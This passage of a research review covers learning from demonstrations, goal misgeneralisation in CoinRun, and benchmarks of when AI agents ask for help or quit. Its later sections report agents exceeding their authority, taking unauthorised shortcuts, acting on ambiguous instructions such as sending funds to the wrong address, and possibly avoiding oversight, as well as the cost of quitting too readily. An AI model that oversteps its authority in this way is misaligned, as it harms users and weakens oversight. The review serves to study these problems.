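Here γ is slightly below 1 and discounts later rewards, and the maximum is over all actions a′ available in the next state. The formula works for any recorded step, whoever chose the action, so the simplest way to use a demonstration is to put it in the buffer.

If 500 demonstrated steps share a buffer of 100,000 with the agent's own, they make up only 0.5% of an average batch. *Active Deep Q-learning with Demonstration* (Chen, Tangkaratt and colleagues, 2018) builds on DQfD, an earlier method that never deletes demonstrations and draws them more often than other steps. Hou and Eiben also reweight the training data, by keeping two buffers and taking half of every batch from each. With 500 demonstrated steps and 100,000 of the agent's own, each demonstrated step comes up 200 times as often as each of the agent's.

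A demonstration also gives no information about the actions the demonstrator didn't take. Suppose the player steers right at the edge, and the network correctly gives "right" a value of 0.9. It has never trained on "left" in that state, so its value for "left" could be anything. If that value were 1.2, the agent would steer left. Because the formula uses the highest value in the next state, the error would also raise the values of the states that lead to the edge. Practice can correct this, since the kart will go left, fall off and receive a low reward. A physical robot would have to physically make the same kind of mistake, perhaps many times.

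An added imitation loss can prevent some of these mistakes. For each demonstrated state, DQfD adds the penalty

max [Q(s, a) + M × 1(a ≠ a_E)] − Q(s, a_E)

Here a_E is the demonstrator's action, and the middle term adds a margin M to the value of every other action. Chen and colleagues set M to 0.8. Suppose the demonstrator chose right, and the network's values are 0.9 for right, 0.5 for straight and 1.2 for left. The highest total is 1.2 + 0.8 = 2.0, and the penalty is 2.0 − 0.9 = 1.1. The penalty reaches zero only when the value of right is at least 0.8 higher than both of the others, so the agent can learn to avoid left without the kart first falling off.

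But the margin doesn't come from any reward. If the agent asks once at the pillar and the player goes left, the penalty pushes the value of "right" 0.8 below that of "left", although both are equally good. The penalty also keeps the agent copying a demonstrator's mistakes, even when the rewards favour another action. In two of Chen and colleagues' four tasks, agents that first trained on recordings of an imperfect demonstrator got worse when they began to practise, and had to unlearn some of what they had copied.

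A demonstration can also be a starting point for exploration. If a robot gets a reward only when a memory card is fully in its slot, random movements may never earn it. If a person first brings the card to the opening, the robot can practise the last few millimetres. Once it can insert the card from there, it can learn the approach.

The agent may come to depend on being rescued. Suppose the kart gets back from the edge to the middle 20% of the time by itself, and every time when the player takes over. If the player always takes over at the edge, every visit ends well, and the agent may learn that the edge is worth nearly 1, when its value without the player is 0.2. The agent would then have little reason to stay in the middle.

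Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, warn that when people keep making long interventions that end in success, the robot's value estimates become too high, especially early on, and training can become unstable. They found that the robot improved faster when the person made specific corrections and otherwise let it explore. The person also steps in less often as the robot improves.

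A direct way to check whether a trained agent depends on human help is to test it without any. *ReF-HIL (2026)* describes a method that shapes a robot's value estimates around the actions people chose, and includes separate tests without help on five physical tasks.

### Requested demonstrations against the same number given otherwise

Chen and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether it matters when an agent asks for demonstrations. Their agents learned four standard control tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, swinging up a two-part pendulum (Acrobot), driving an underpowered car up a hill (Mountain Car) and landing a spacecraft (Lunar Lander). The demonstrator provided five consecutive steps per request, up to a fixed total for all of training. An agent asked when its uncertainty was high compared with its uncertainty in recent steps.

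The demonstrators were partly trained networks, chosen because they were decent but imperfect. On all four tasks, their average score was too low to count as solving the task, so an agent had to outperform its demonstrator to succeed.

The researchers compared five ways of using the budget, with two kinds of network. One, called bootstrapped, makes ten separate value predictions and measures how much they disagree. The other, called noisy, adds learned random variation to its last layer and measures the resulting variance. The table gives the median number of practice steps, in thousands, before an agent solved the task, over 20 runs:

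| Task and demonstrated steps | Network | No help | Recorded before training | Asked until budget ran out | Asked at random | Asked when uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole, 200 | Bootstrapped | 8 | 7.5 | 8 | 7.5 | 7 |
| Pole, 200 | Noisy | 13 | 8 | 10 | 10 | 9.5 |
| Acrobot, 100 | Bootstrapped | 57 | 38 | 45 | 31 | 25 |
| Acrobot, 100 | Noisy | 114 | 95 | 73 | 55 | 8 |
| Mountain Car, 500 | Bootstrapped | 210 | 140 | 170 | 100 | 85 |
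| Mountain Car, 500 | Noisy | 190 | 300 | 295 | 170 | 230 |
| Lunar Lander, 3,000 | Bootstrapped | 260 | 500 | 310 | 217.5 | 205 |
| Lunar Lander, 3,000 | Noisy | 355 | 402.5 | 500 | 160 | 47.5 |

In seven of the eight comparisons, agents that asked for demonstrations when uncertain needed less practice than agents that asked at random. With the bootstrapped network, they needed 6% to 19% less. With the noisy network, they needed 85% less on Acrobot and 70% less on Lunar Lander, but 35% more on Mountain Car, where they also needed more than agents that got no help. These figures are medians, which don't show how much the runs varied, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

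Much of the benefit seems to come from spreading the requests over training. Asking at random times beat recording the same number of steps beforehand in six of the eight comparisons and tied in one. The recordings covered few episodes. The Acrobot demonstrator took 128 steps on average to finish an episode, so 100 recorded steps covered less than one, and 3,000 steps of Lunar Lander covered about four. An agent that asks throughout training gets help in many more situations, even if it chooses when to ask at random. Spending the whole budget at the start was sometimes worse than having no demonstrator, probably because the agent had not yet reached the states where help would matter.

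The quality of the answers also mattered. On Lunar Lander, Chen and colleagues tried an otherwise perfect demonstrator that took a random action 40% of the time. Agents learned more slowly from it and ended with lower scores, whether they asked for demonstrations or used recordings. With a mediocre but consistent demonstrator, the agent that asked did almost as well as with a perfect one, while the agent that used recordings still did poorly.

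EARLY, Hou and Eiben's method of asking for whole episodes, has been compared with letting people choose which demonstrations to give. The agent had to steer a point around obstacles to a goal. Its reward was −1 for each step, −1,000 for a collision and +1,000 for reaching the goal. In each of three versions of the task, the agent could ask a path-planning program for 60 demonstrations during 100,000 steps of practice.

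On the easiest version, EARLY reached the program's level after about 40,000 steps. A method that recorded 60 demonstrations from random starting points before training needed about 97,000. On the two harder versions, only EARLY reached that level. Behavioural cloning and another imitation method failed on all three.

Hou and Eiben then had 18 people demonstrate the easiest version with a joystick. The agent needed about 93,000 steps of practice to converge when people chose the starting points, and about 54,000 when EARLY chose them. People also spent less than half as much time on their 60 demonstrations when EARLY chose. Nine people said they tried to spread their starting points evenly, while four said they looked for places with several equally good routes to the goal. Hou and Eiben argue that people misjudge what an agent finds hard, so many of their demonstrations are redundant.

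However, EARLY differs from the method it beat in more than the choice of starting points. It collects demonstrations during practice instead of beforehand, and it uses a different reinforcement learning algorithm, soft actor-critic (SAC) instead of deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG). Hou and Eiben didn't test an agent using SAC with random or human-chosen starting points, which might have done just as well.

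A closer comparison is with a method that also uses SAC and asks when uncertain, but requests a few steps at a time. With the same total number of demonstrated steps, it needed about 80,000 steps of practice when the planning program gave the demonstrations and 69,000 when people did. According to Hou and Eiben, it used most of its demonstrations to learn how to get out of dead ends, while whole episodes showed the agent how to avoid them. This is evidence that longer demonstrations help, but it doesn't show how much the uncertainty measure contributed.

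### People who correct robots as they practise

In the best-known recent work on physical robots, the person usually decides when to step in. HIL-SERL, a system by Luo and colleagues, starts with 20 to 30 demonstrations. The robot then practises while a person watches and can take over, as in HG-DAgger, but HIL-SERL uses reinforcement learning to learn from the corrections.

HIL-SERL also has two buffers and samples equally from them. The person's corrections go into both, while the robot's own steps go only into the practice buffer. Corrections are therefore sampled at the same high rate as demonstrations, and the robot can also compare them with the results of acting alone. The reward comes from an image classifier that detects whether the task is finished. Luo and colleagues train it on about 200 images of success and 1,000 of failure, and its accuracy is usually above 95%.

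After one to two and a half hours of practice per task, the robot succeeded in every trial on most of the tasks. Luo and colleagues compared it with policies trained by imitation on the same amount of human data:

| Task | Imitation | HIL-SERL | Time per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a memory card | 29% | 100% | 8.3 s → 4.8 s |
| Plugging in a USB cable | 26% | 100% | 13.4 s → 6.7 s |
| Clipping a cable in place | 95% | 100% | 7.2 s → 4.2 s |
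| Fitting the top panel of a shelf | 35% | 100% | 8.9 s → 2.4 s |

The robot also became faster than the policies that copied people. Because the discount factor γ makes a late success worth less, a reinforcement learner earns a higher return by dropping a demonstrator's hesitations. This comparison measures the benefit of adding reinforcement learning to a fixed amount of human data. It doesn't isolate the effect of the corrections, although Luo and colleagues report that these were crucial for tasks that were hard to learn from scratch.

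Some tasks happen too fast for a person to take over and correct the robot partway through. Luo and colleagues therefore supplied 30 demonstrations in advance for a task in which the robot used a whip to knock a single block out of a wooden tower.

The robotics company Physical Intelligence applied a related method to a much larger vision-language-action model. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$*, describe how the robot learned to make espresso, fold laundry and assemble boxes:

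1. The robot attempts the task, and someone records whether it succeeded. In some episodes an expert watches and can take over.
2. A second network learns to predict how many steps remain until success, with a large penalty for episodes that end in failure.
3. The system labels each action "positive" or "negative", depending on whether it brought success closer than expected.
4. The policy trains on all the data, good and bad, with the label as an extra input. In use, the robot always receives the label "positive".

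Suppose the network predicts that 60 steps remain. If it predicts 40 after the next 10 steps, the robot is 60 − 10 − 40 = 10 steps ahead of the forecast, and the action counts as good. If it predicts 70, the robot is 20 steps behind. The threshold for a good action depends on the task. The policy can therefore learn from a failed attempt without copying it, which is impossible in plain behavioural cloning.

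Amin and colleagues make an exception for corrections, which they always label "positive" on the assumption that the expert's actions are always good. They acknowledge that taking over is disruptive and that even experts don't always do it well. In their view, corrections mainly fix large mistakes and help with exploration, and do little for subtler matters such as speed. They contrast this with the theory behind DAgger, where the demonstrator's labels are all the learner needs.

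The network that predicts success also trains on episodes that an expert rescued, so it may underestimate how serious a mistake would be without an expert there, as in the example of the kart and the player. Amin and colleagues also start each round of training from the original model instead of the latest one, because this reduces drift between rounds.

The full method more than doubled the number of successful espressos and folded items per hour on the hardest tasks, and roughly halved the failure rate. The robot made espresso for 13 hours without stopping. These gains come from corrections and unassisted practice together, so they don't measure the effect of the corrections alone.

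A person decides when to intervene in both systems, so neither shows that a robot can recognise when it needs help. *Semantics-to-Contact (2026)* mentions an exception, a system that brings in a person based on a diffusion policy's uncertainty.

### Language models that take over from each other

A language-model agent that repairs software works in turns. In each turn, it writes its reasoning and a command, such as opening a file or running a test, and then receives the result. Its input includes the whole history so far, so an early misjudgement about where a bug lies stays there for the rest of the task. The usual way to train a small model for this work is behavioural cloning, which here means fine-tuning it on complete runs by a stronger model.

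Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections*, measured how far such a model drifts. They ran student models and their teacher 50 times each on ten problems and converted the histories into lists of numbers to compare them. The distance between student and teacher dipped until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30 and then kept growing, even though the students had trained on the teacher's runs.

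Their remedy is to let the student start and the teacher finish:

1. The system picks a turn between 0 and 30 at random.
2. The student works on the problem until that turn.
3. The teacher takes over with the student's history in front of it, rewritten in the teacher's own format. Nothing tells it that another model wrote the earlier turns.
4. If the finished repair passes the project's tests, the run joins the training data. The student trains only on the teacher's turns.

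In one run, the student spent 29 turns looking for a bug without finding it. The teacher then took over and found and fixed the bug, which gave the training data an example of recovering from a long, failed search.

Lauffer and colleagues tested a 32-billion-parameter student model on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. The student solved 31.2% of them at first, and 36.0% after fine-tuning on 3,000 complete runs by the teacher, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When it was fine-tuned instead on 2,000 complete runs and 961 that the student had started, it solved 40.0%, or 20 more problems than with the complete runs alone. The mixture also worked better than student-started runs alone.

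When the student also trained on its own turns, it solved only 31.8%, losing nearly all the gain. Lauffer and colleagues also found that the score fell from 40.0% to 36.4% when they kept runs that had passed the tests even though the agent had repeated the same action several times or read files over and over. These runs made up less than 4% of the total. An asking agent that stores everything around a request could run into both problems.

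Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) stay closer to the original DAgger in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, using its optional version, in which the teacher controls a random share of the turns that shrinks during training. The student trains on the action the teacher would have taken at every turn. The teacher's early help keeps the student out of hopeless situations, much as it got Mario past obstacles.

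Li and colleagues trained two small students, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, on 2,338 software problems with the same teacher throughout. They tested them on the 466 problems from SWE-bench Verified that ran on their system:

| Training | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Fine-tuning on the teacher's complete runs | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| Student acts alone, teacher scores its words | 23.4% | 26.2% |
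| Student starts, teacher finishes | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| Student and teacher share the turns at random | 27.3% | 29.8% |

DAgger, in which the student and teacher share the turns, improved on plain fine-tuning by 4.4 and 6.4 percentage points. It also did better than letting the student act alone while the teacher scored each word. That scoring requires the teacher's probabilities for every word, which a person can't provide, whereas DAgger needs only the action the teacher would take.

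Li and colleagues also checked whether the gain came from less covariate shift. They had the 4B student work alone on 100 problems and measured how far its word probabilities were from the teacher's in the situations it reached. With plain fine-tuning, the gap fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then widened to about 0.126 as training continued. When the models had shared the turns, the gap stayed near 0.10.

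In both studies, the teacher takes over at random, regardless of the student's uncertainty. Li and colleagues' teacher also labels every turn, which is an ask rate of 100%. Both teachers are language models, so the results are little evidence of how a person's slower and less consistent answers would work.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

The best-supported claim is that corrections help when they are given in states the learner itself reached. Both language-model studies compared such corrections with plain fine-tuning, using the same student and teacher, and found gains of about four to six percentage points. These gains are useful, but the students still fail most of the problems. The robot results also suggest that corrections help, though they combine corrections with practice.

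There is much less evidence that choosing the moments by uncertainty adds to this. Of the studies here, only Chen and colleagues' compares uncertain with random moments while keeping the learner and the budget the same. It covers four small simulated tasks, and choosing by uncertainty did clearly worse on one of them. Karamcheti and colleagues found that choosing questions about images by uncertainty often worked no better than choosing them at random, which is another reason for caution.

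Lauffer and colleagues' method could be used for a simple test of this in language models. The system could switch to the teacher when the student is highly uncertain instead of at a random turn, with the same number of teacher turns overall. There is weak evidence in their data that timing matters. Students trained on runs with a switch in the first six turns solved 31.0% of the problems, compared with 32.6% for switches between turns 16 and 30, a difference of only eight problems.

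The third claim is that the gain carries over to new environments. Chen and colleagues tested their agents in the same environments the agents had trained in, with new random starts, as did Hou and Eiben. Luo and colleagues' robot could cope with objects that moved during an attempt, and Amin and colleagues' robot folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours. The laundry result doesn't show how a robot without corrections would have done in the same home.

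Li and colleagues provide the clearest comparison because they tested their students both on 100 problems held back from the training collection and on SWE-bench Verified, a different collection that they call out-of-domain. Sharing the turns beat plain fine-tuning by 2 points for the 4B student and 7 points for the 8B student on the held-back problems, and by 4.4 and 6.4 points on SWE-bench Verified. The gain therefore carried over to the different collection, but the change was mild, since both collections involve repairing real software with the same tools and passing its tests. Unlike CoinRun, none of these experiments separates two goals that coincided in training, so an agent could do well in all of them and still have learned the wrong goal.

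## Testing whether the agent asks when it should

An agent that has learned the wrong goal can do well in any test that resembles its training. To find out whether the agent's rule for when to ask would catch the problem, researchers need a test in which the right and wrong goals lead to different behaviour. They also need a fair comparison, because almost any agent does better when a competent demonstrator chooses some of its actions.

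### A test in five steps

A full test would go like this:

1. The designers hold out a real shift. They train the agent and set its asking rule without using the changed environment. The change has to separate things that always went together in training, so new starting positions in the same game aren't enough.
2. They run the rule with many thresholds and plot the average return against the ask rate.
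3. They plot the same curve for an agent that asks at random.
4. They find the first serious mistake in each episode and check whether the agent asked before or after it.
5. They retrain the agent on the answers and test it in new episodes with no demonstrator available.

Without the third step, an evaluator can easily credit the asking rule with gains that come from the help itself. Suppose an agent scores 6 by itself and its demonstrator scores 9. If the agent hands over a random 30% of its episodes, it will average 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 9 = 6.9. An asking rule that scores 6.8 with the same amount of help is better than no help, but slightly worse than asking at random.

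The fourth step shows whether the agent asks before or after it goes wrong, which may not be visible in the return. In a game where mistakes can be recovered from, an agent that asks too late may score as well as one that asks in time. If the agent could break a vase on the kitchen counter, only asking in time is useful, because the damage can't be undone.

### The coin and the wall

The best-known test of goal misgeneralisation is CoinRun, a game in which an agent learned to run to the right-hand wall instead of to the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a version in which the agent starts at the left of each level. Reaching the coin earns a reward of 10 and ends the level, and anything else earns 0. In training, the coin is always at the right-hand wall, so running to the wall earns as much as looking for the coin. In the test levels, the coin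 is in a random place that the agent can reach.

Designers who foresee this problem can largely prevent it by varying the coin's position during training. The more training levels had a randomly placed coin, the less often the agent ignored the coin in the test. A replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) spread the coins over only the last fifth of each level, and the agent learned to find them anywhere. Asking for help is meant for changes that designers didn't think to include in training.

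Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested whether asking for help could make up for having learned the wrong goal. They trained one agent on ordinary levels and a second, which served as the demonstrator, on levels with the coin moved. The first agent then played 1,000 shifted levels, and each time it asked for help, the demonstrator supplied one action. The first agent didn't learn from these answers, so the experiment covers the first four steps of the test but not the fifth.

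Five of the rules used the agent's confidence in its actions, measured by the highest probability, the entropy and similar scores. Two others used Deep SVDD, an anomaly detector that learns to map ordinary observations into a small sphere and scores a new one by its distance from the centre. One detector received the game image, and the other received the agent's internal features, which are the numbers its network computes from the image just before choosing an action.

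Every rule did better than no help, even with very few requests. But asking at random clearly beat all five confidence rules and did about as well as the detector that used internal features. The detector that used images was only slightly better than the confidence rules.

The timing of the requests helps to explain this. With the confidence rules, the agent rarely asked when it came across the coin in the middle of a level. It mostly asked at the far wall, after it had run past the coin. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent detects there that the level hasn't ended as expected. A simpler explanation is that the agent had almost no training at the wall, because reaching the coin there ended the level during training. Either way, one action of help at the wall achieves little. The demonstrator may step back towards the coin, but the agent will run right again unless it keeps asking.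 Random requests are spread over the whole level, so some come early enough to help.

### What a steady ask rate reveals

Trinh and colleagues set the thresholds at percentiles of the scores from ordinary levels. For example, an agent with a threshold at the 20th percentile of confidence would ask at 20% of its steps in the original game. The ask rate for each threshold hardly changed in the shifted game.

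A designer with a fixed budget might welcome an ask rate that stays near 20%, but it means the score barely changed in response to the shift. Suppose the misplaced coin is in view for a tenth of the steps. If it always pushed the agent's confidence below the threshold, the ask rate would be 0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 20% = 28%. A rate near 20% therefore means the coin prompted few, if any, extra requests.

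The overall ask rate can stay the same even when the requests occur in different places. Since the agent asked more than average at the wall and the overall rate didn't change, it must have asked less than average elsewhere. So an ask rate that stays on target after deployment is poor evidence that conditions haven't changed, or that the requests still come at useful moments.

### Does the agent represent the coin?

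To find out how much better an asking rule could be, Trinh and colleagues trained two rules by reinforcement learning on the shifted levels. Designers couldn't do this for a shift they hadn't foreseen, so these rules only give an idea of what is possible. Both did far better than random asking, and even better than the demonstrator playing alone. They asked in very different places:

| Input to the rule | Ask rate with the coin present | Ask rate with the coin absent |
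|---|---|---|
| Game image | 11.4% | 0% |
| Agent's internal features | 6.1% | 13.4% |

With the rule that received the image, the agent asked for help only when there was a coin. With the rule that received the agent's features, it tended to ask near ledges, where the demonstrator could show the agent whether and how far to jump. Many of the coins were on ledges, so this second rule worked well without detecting coins. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's features don't represent the coin at all, and that this is why rules based on the agent's internal state fail.

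The features may lack information about the coin, but the evidence is indirect. Reinforcement learning reinforces whatever earns reward, and the ledges were a very good substitute for the coin, so training could produce a rule that ignores the coin even if the features contained that information. The two ask rates also differ by a factor of more than two. The positions of the ledges might explain the difference, but the rates alone can't show that the features contain no trace of the coin. The features also come from a single layer, so an earlier layer could register the coin even if this one doesn't.

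Missing information can't be the whole explanation either. The anomaly detector that received the game image had the coin in its input and still did little better than the confidence rules. Trinh and colleagues point out that the coin takes up very few pixels compared with the background, the ground and the monsters. A detector that flags anything unusual has no way to distinguish the few pixels that matter from the rest.

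A more direct test would be to train a simple classifier to tell from the features whether the image contains a coin, using levels with as many coins off ledges as on them. Researchers could also erase only the coin from an image and measure how much the features change. If the classifier did no better than chance and the features stayed the same, the inference would hold. If the classifier succeeded, the agent would already have the information, and a better asking rule might fix the problem without retraining the agent.

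### Handing over the rest of the level

A follow-up by Czempin, Trinh and colleagues, which Plaut summarises in his February 2026 research agenda, changed requests so that the demonstrator takes over until the end of the level. In the new random comparison, the agent hands over the whole level with probability p, decided at the start of each level. As p rises from 0 to 1, the average return rises linearly from the agent's score to the demonstrator's.

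Two simple rules did best: asking when the agent's highest action probability is low, and asking with a small fixed probability at every step. An ensemble and both Deep SVDD detectors did not beat the straight line. Plaut suggests that researchers usually design such detectors for more obvious changes than a small yellow object in a new place.

The rule with a fixed probability per step is the kind of random asking that did so well in the 2024 experiment, and it was also the best method in the follow-up. It works as a rough timer. With a probability of 0.5% per step, the agent has a 39% chance of having asked within 100 steps and a 99% chance within 1,000. If the agent happens to collect the coin on its way, the level ends early, often before any request. Otherwise the level continues, and the demonstrator almost certainly takes over.

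The rule based on the highest probability may have improved for a similar reason. If the agent still asks mostly at the wall, the demonstrator can now walk all the way back to the coin, so a late request helps much more than it did when help came one action at a time. The gains were still small. Plaut's graph only covers returns from 8.2 to 9.6, so the agent must have collected the coin in about four levels out of five without help, presumably because the coin was often in its path.

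Late requests work in CoinRun because nothing bad happens at the wall, as Plaut acknowledges. He suggests a version in which the agent dies if it reaches the wrong goal. Google DeepMind (2022) describes an agent that is penalised for pursuing the wrong goal. In training, it learned to follow another player that visited coloured spheres in the right order. When the researchers replaced that player with one that visited them in the wrong order, the agent kept following, even though it could observe its negative rewards. A timer would eventually bring in a demonstrator here too, but only after the agent had repeatedly lost points.

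### Beyond one game

CoinRun might be an unusually bad case for rules about when to ask. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) presents a broader benchmark, YRC-Bench (short for "yield and request control"), and compares 23 methods in 19 environments: three grid mazes, eleven video games and five tasks for a simulated robot arm. As in the CoinRun experiments, the agent has to choose its rule without access to the demonstrator or the changed environment.

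YRC-Bench subtracts a penalty from the agent's return for each step the demonstrator controls, instead of plotting return against ask rate. The penalty per step is α × R̄, where R̄ is the demonstrator's average reward per step and α is between 0 and 1. If the demonstrator earns 10 points in 100 steps, R̄ is 0.1. At α = 0.5, 40 steps of help subtract 40 × 0.05 = 2 points. At α = 1, an agent that always asks ends up with about zero. Users will differ in how much they value the demonstrator's time, so a method's score is the area under the curve of its penalized return plotted against α.

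Designers can't tune a threshold on a shift they have never seen, so Danesh and colleagues rehearse one:

1. They train a weaker agent on a small number of training tasks, so that it performs badly on the rest.
2. The original agent, which is good at all the training tasks, plays the demonstrator.
3. They try out different thresholds on this pair in the training environment, and keep the one with the best score.

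In 14 of the 19 environments, the best-performing method used this rehearsal. But the rehearsal requires a rough idea of how badly the agent will perform after the shift. Danesh and colleagues left out environments in which they couldn't produce a suitable weak agent, and they note that the rehearsal worked poorly in many of those, so 14 of 19 probably overstates how well the method works.

No method was the best in more than three environments, and asking at random at a tuned rate beat more sophisticated rules in several. Confidence scores did significantly better than Deep SVDD in 10 of the 19 environments, although the detector that used internal features had done better in the 2024 CoinRun experiment. A designer can't assume that a rule that worked in one environment will be right for another.

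Rules trained directly on the changed environment did much better in 10 environments, so there was often a good rule that the other methods failed to find. In 15 of the 19 environments, these trained rules worked better when they received the raw observations. That supports a weaker version of the claim about the coin: an agent that has only practised acting alone doesn't develop features that make it easy for a rule to detect when the agent needs help.

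YRC-Bench includes CoinRun, but it varies the difficulty of the levels, which tests whether an agent asks when it lacks skill. The agent that runs past the coin has the skill it needs but has learned the wrong goal, so a rule for when to ask could do well on YRC-Bench and still miss a misgeneralised goal.

### With the help switched off

None of these experiments includes the fifth step, learning from the answers. Trinh and colleagues list it as future work. Plaut's agenda still lists it as an open project, and he writes that, to his knowledge, nobody has studied learning from demonstrations as a remedy for goal misgeneralisation.

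The gap still seems to be open. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which appeared three months later, examines the related question of whether an agent's training pipeline predicts how it will behave. It covers agents from over 100 pipelines, each tested in more than 250 changed environments. Training on requested demonstrations would be one more stage in such a pipeline, but the study was not designed to test rules for when an agent should ask.

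An experiment on CoinRun should compare an agent that trains on requested demonstrations with two controls: one that gets the same number of demonstrations at random moments, and one that trains in the shifted levels without any. The second control is needed because an agent can evidently gain a lot from the shifted levels without a demonstrator. In *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023), an agent with a special learning algorithm kept training in shifted levels without reward information. It then got the coin 71.7% of the time, 16.2 percentage points above the study's baseline, while a standard agent was only 3.6 points above the baseline.

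The timing of the requests would also affect what the agent learns. If it asks mostly at the wall, its new demonstrations will start at the wall and lead back to the coin. It could learn to run to the wall first, then turn round. With the help switched off, it would collect many more coins but would still have learned the wrong task. A second shift, such as a deadly wall or a time limit too short for the detour, would expose this.

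### Language models that can quit

Mistakes by language-model agents that use email, bank accounts or smart locks have more serious consequences than missing a coin in CoinRun. Plaut notes that, unlike with CoinRun, there is no obvious way to train an expert for such tasks. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) therefore studied a simpler agent that can stop and explain why, which amounts to making a request without getting an answer.

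Researchers tested 12 models on the 144 tasks of ToolEmu, a benchmark in which a language model simulates the tools and their results. The instructions are harmless but leave out something important. In one example, a user asks the agent to withdraw all their Bitcoin to the address in a note, but the note contains two. An agent with the standard prompt sends the money to the first one.

Bonagiri and colleagues compared this standard prompt with two others. The simple one only adds that the agent may quit. Under the detailed one, the agent must quit if, for instance, it can't rule out negative consequences or needs more information to act safely, but should carry on if a definitely safe action is available. Another language model scored each run from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness. On average, the detailed prompt raised safety by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. The simple prompt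 raised safety by only 0.17, which suggests that models tend to continue unless they are told firmly when to stop.

The study didn't include random quitting, but a rough calculation is possible. An agent that quits before it does anything has made no risky tool calls, so it should get the full 3 points for safety. If it quit at random at the start of a share q of the tasks, its expected safety score would be 3q plus (1 − q) times its score with the standard prompt:

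| Model | Safety, standard prompt | Safety, detailed prompt | Quit rate | Expected safety, random quitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 | 2.22 | 72% | 2.45 |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 | 1.87 | 58% | 2.11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.85 | 1.14 | 19% | 1.25 |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 | 2.11 | 12% | 1.93 |

Only GPT-5 did better than random quitting would have. The other models may have quit some tasks after already doing something risky. The safety scores alone are therefore weak evidence that the models chose the right tasks to quit.

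The helpfulness scores are better evidence. Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72% of the tasks and lost only 0.015 points of helpfulness, while quitting at random would presumably have lowered its score much more. Bonagiri and colleagues take this to mean that agents mostly quit tasks they would have got wrong anyway. But the scores were only about 1 out of 3 to begin with, and the model that assigned them may have given credit for a sensible explanation. GPT-4o, by contrast, lost 0.31 points. ToolEmu's tasks are also risky by design, so the experiment doesn't show how often the same prompt would make an agent quit ordinary tasks.

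Plaut, who supervised the study, points out that it also lacks a control for the detailed prompt's instruction to be careful, which alone might have made the agent safer. He and his colleagues plan to test a prompt that urges caution without mentioning quitting. The existing results suggest that this control matters. Llama 3.3 70B gained 0.10 points of safety with the simple prompt without quitting any tasks. GPT-5 gained 0.33 points with the detailed prompt while quitting only 12% of the tasks. Those quits could raise the average by at most 0.35 points, so they could explain the whole gain only if nearly every one turned a score of 0 into a 3.

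### Asking before exceeding one's authority

Several benchmarks from 2026 test whether newer models ask for permission. Pochampally (2026), in *DelegationBench*, distinguishes asking for permission from asking for a missing fact. An agent that finds two files with the same name needs to know which one the user means. An agent that is about to delete a file permanently may know every relevant fact and still need the user's approval, so a rule that makes it ask only when it is unsure of the facts could miss this case.

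DelegationBench has 156 scenarios, including 48 pairs that are meant to differ in only one respect. In one pair, the user asks the agent to clean up generated files, and the agent can either move a thumbnail to the trash or delete it for good. Like moving the coin, this shows whether the agent responds to the thing that matters. Pochampally wrote a simple rule that looks for risky words and phrases that signal a missing fact. It agreed with human judges more often than eight of the ten models did, but its decision changed in only 9 of the 48 pairs. The models responded as intended in 46% to 71% of the pairs. (The judges were three computer-science students, who often disagreed with each other.)

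In a second test, the models had to carry out tasks from 48 of the scenarios with simulated tools, instead of judging an action that someone else proposed. All ten chose to ask less often than in the first test, and one model's rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. Asking a model whether it would check with the user is therefore a poor substitute for watching what it does. The three models that Pochampally tested with an explicit written policy followed it almost perfectly, so the models weren't simply unable to follow rules. When a model fails to ask, the test can't distinguish carelessness from a deliberate choice to avoid oversight.

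Other benchmarks measure what happens when an agent goes ahead without asking. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents 648 test cases, each with a permitted way to finish the task and a tempting shortcut that the user hasn't authorised. For 86% of the tasks, at least one run succeeded without overstepping, so agents that took the shortcut usually had a workable alternative.

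*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) presents AuthorizationBench, which tests whether agents stay within the authority they were given, regardless of whether harm results. According to Pochampally's summary, it has 286 tasks based on 44 real cases, and agents exceeded their authority in 10.5% to 26.6% of runs. Agents that asked the user first overstepped less often. Asking may not be the cause, since a cautious agent might both ask more and overstep less. Researchers could test this by running the same agent on the same tasks with and without the option to ask.

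## What can be guaranteed when mistakes cannot be undone

Tests can show that an agent usually asks in time, but that may not be enough if one wrong action would destroy the only copy of a file or crash the only car. In such cases, designers would like a proof that the agent will almost never act alone when it should have asked. A few such proofs exist, but all of them rely on assumptions about the demonstrator or the environment, and a very small problem shows why these are needed.

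### Heaven or Hell

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) call the problem "Heaven or Hell" in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. An agent faces two actions it has never tried. One leads to a reward of 1 at every later step, the other leads to a reward of 0, and neither can be undone. An agent that picks at random has a 50% chance of never getting any further reward. Practice can't improve those odds, because the agent can only find out which action is which by taking one of them.

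Much of learning theory assumes that mistakes can be undone. DAgger's guarantee requires episodes that restart, and other results assume that the agent can always get back to where it was. Some definitions of regret make the assumption implicitly, by comparing the agent with a better policy only in the states the agent itself reaches. An agent in Hell, where no action earns any reward, then has zero regret. Plaut and colleagues instead start the agent and the demonstrator in the same state and let each follow its own path, so a fall into Hell counts against the agent at every remaining step.

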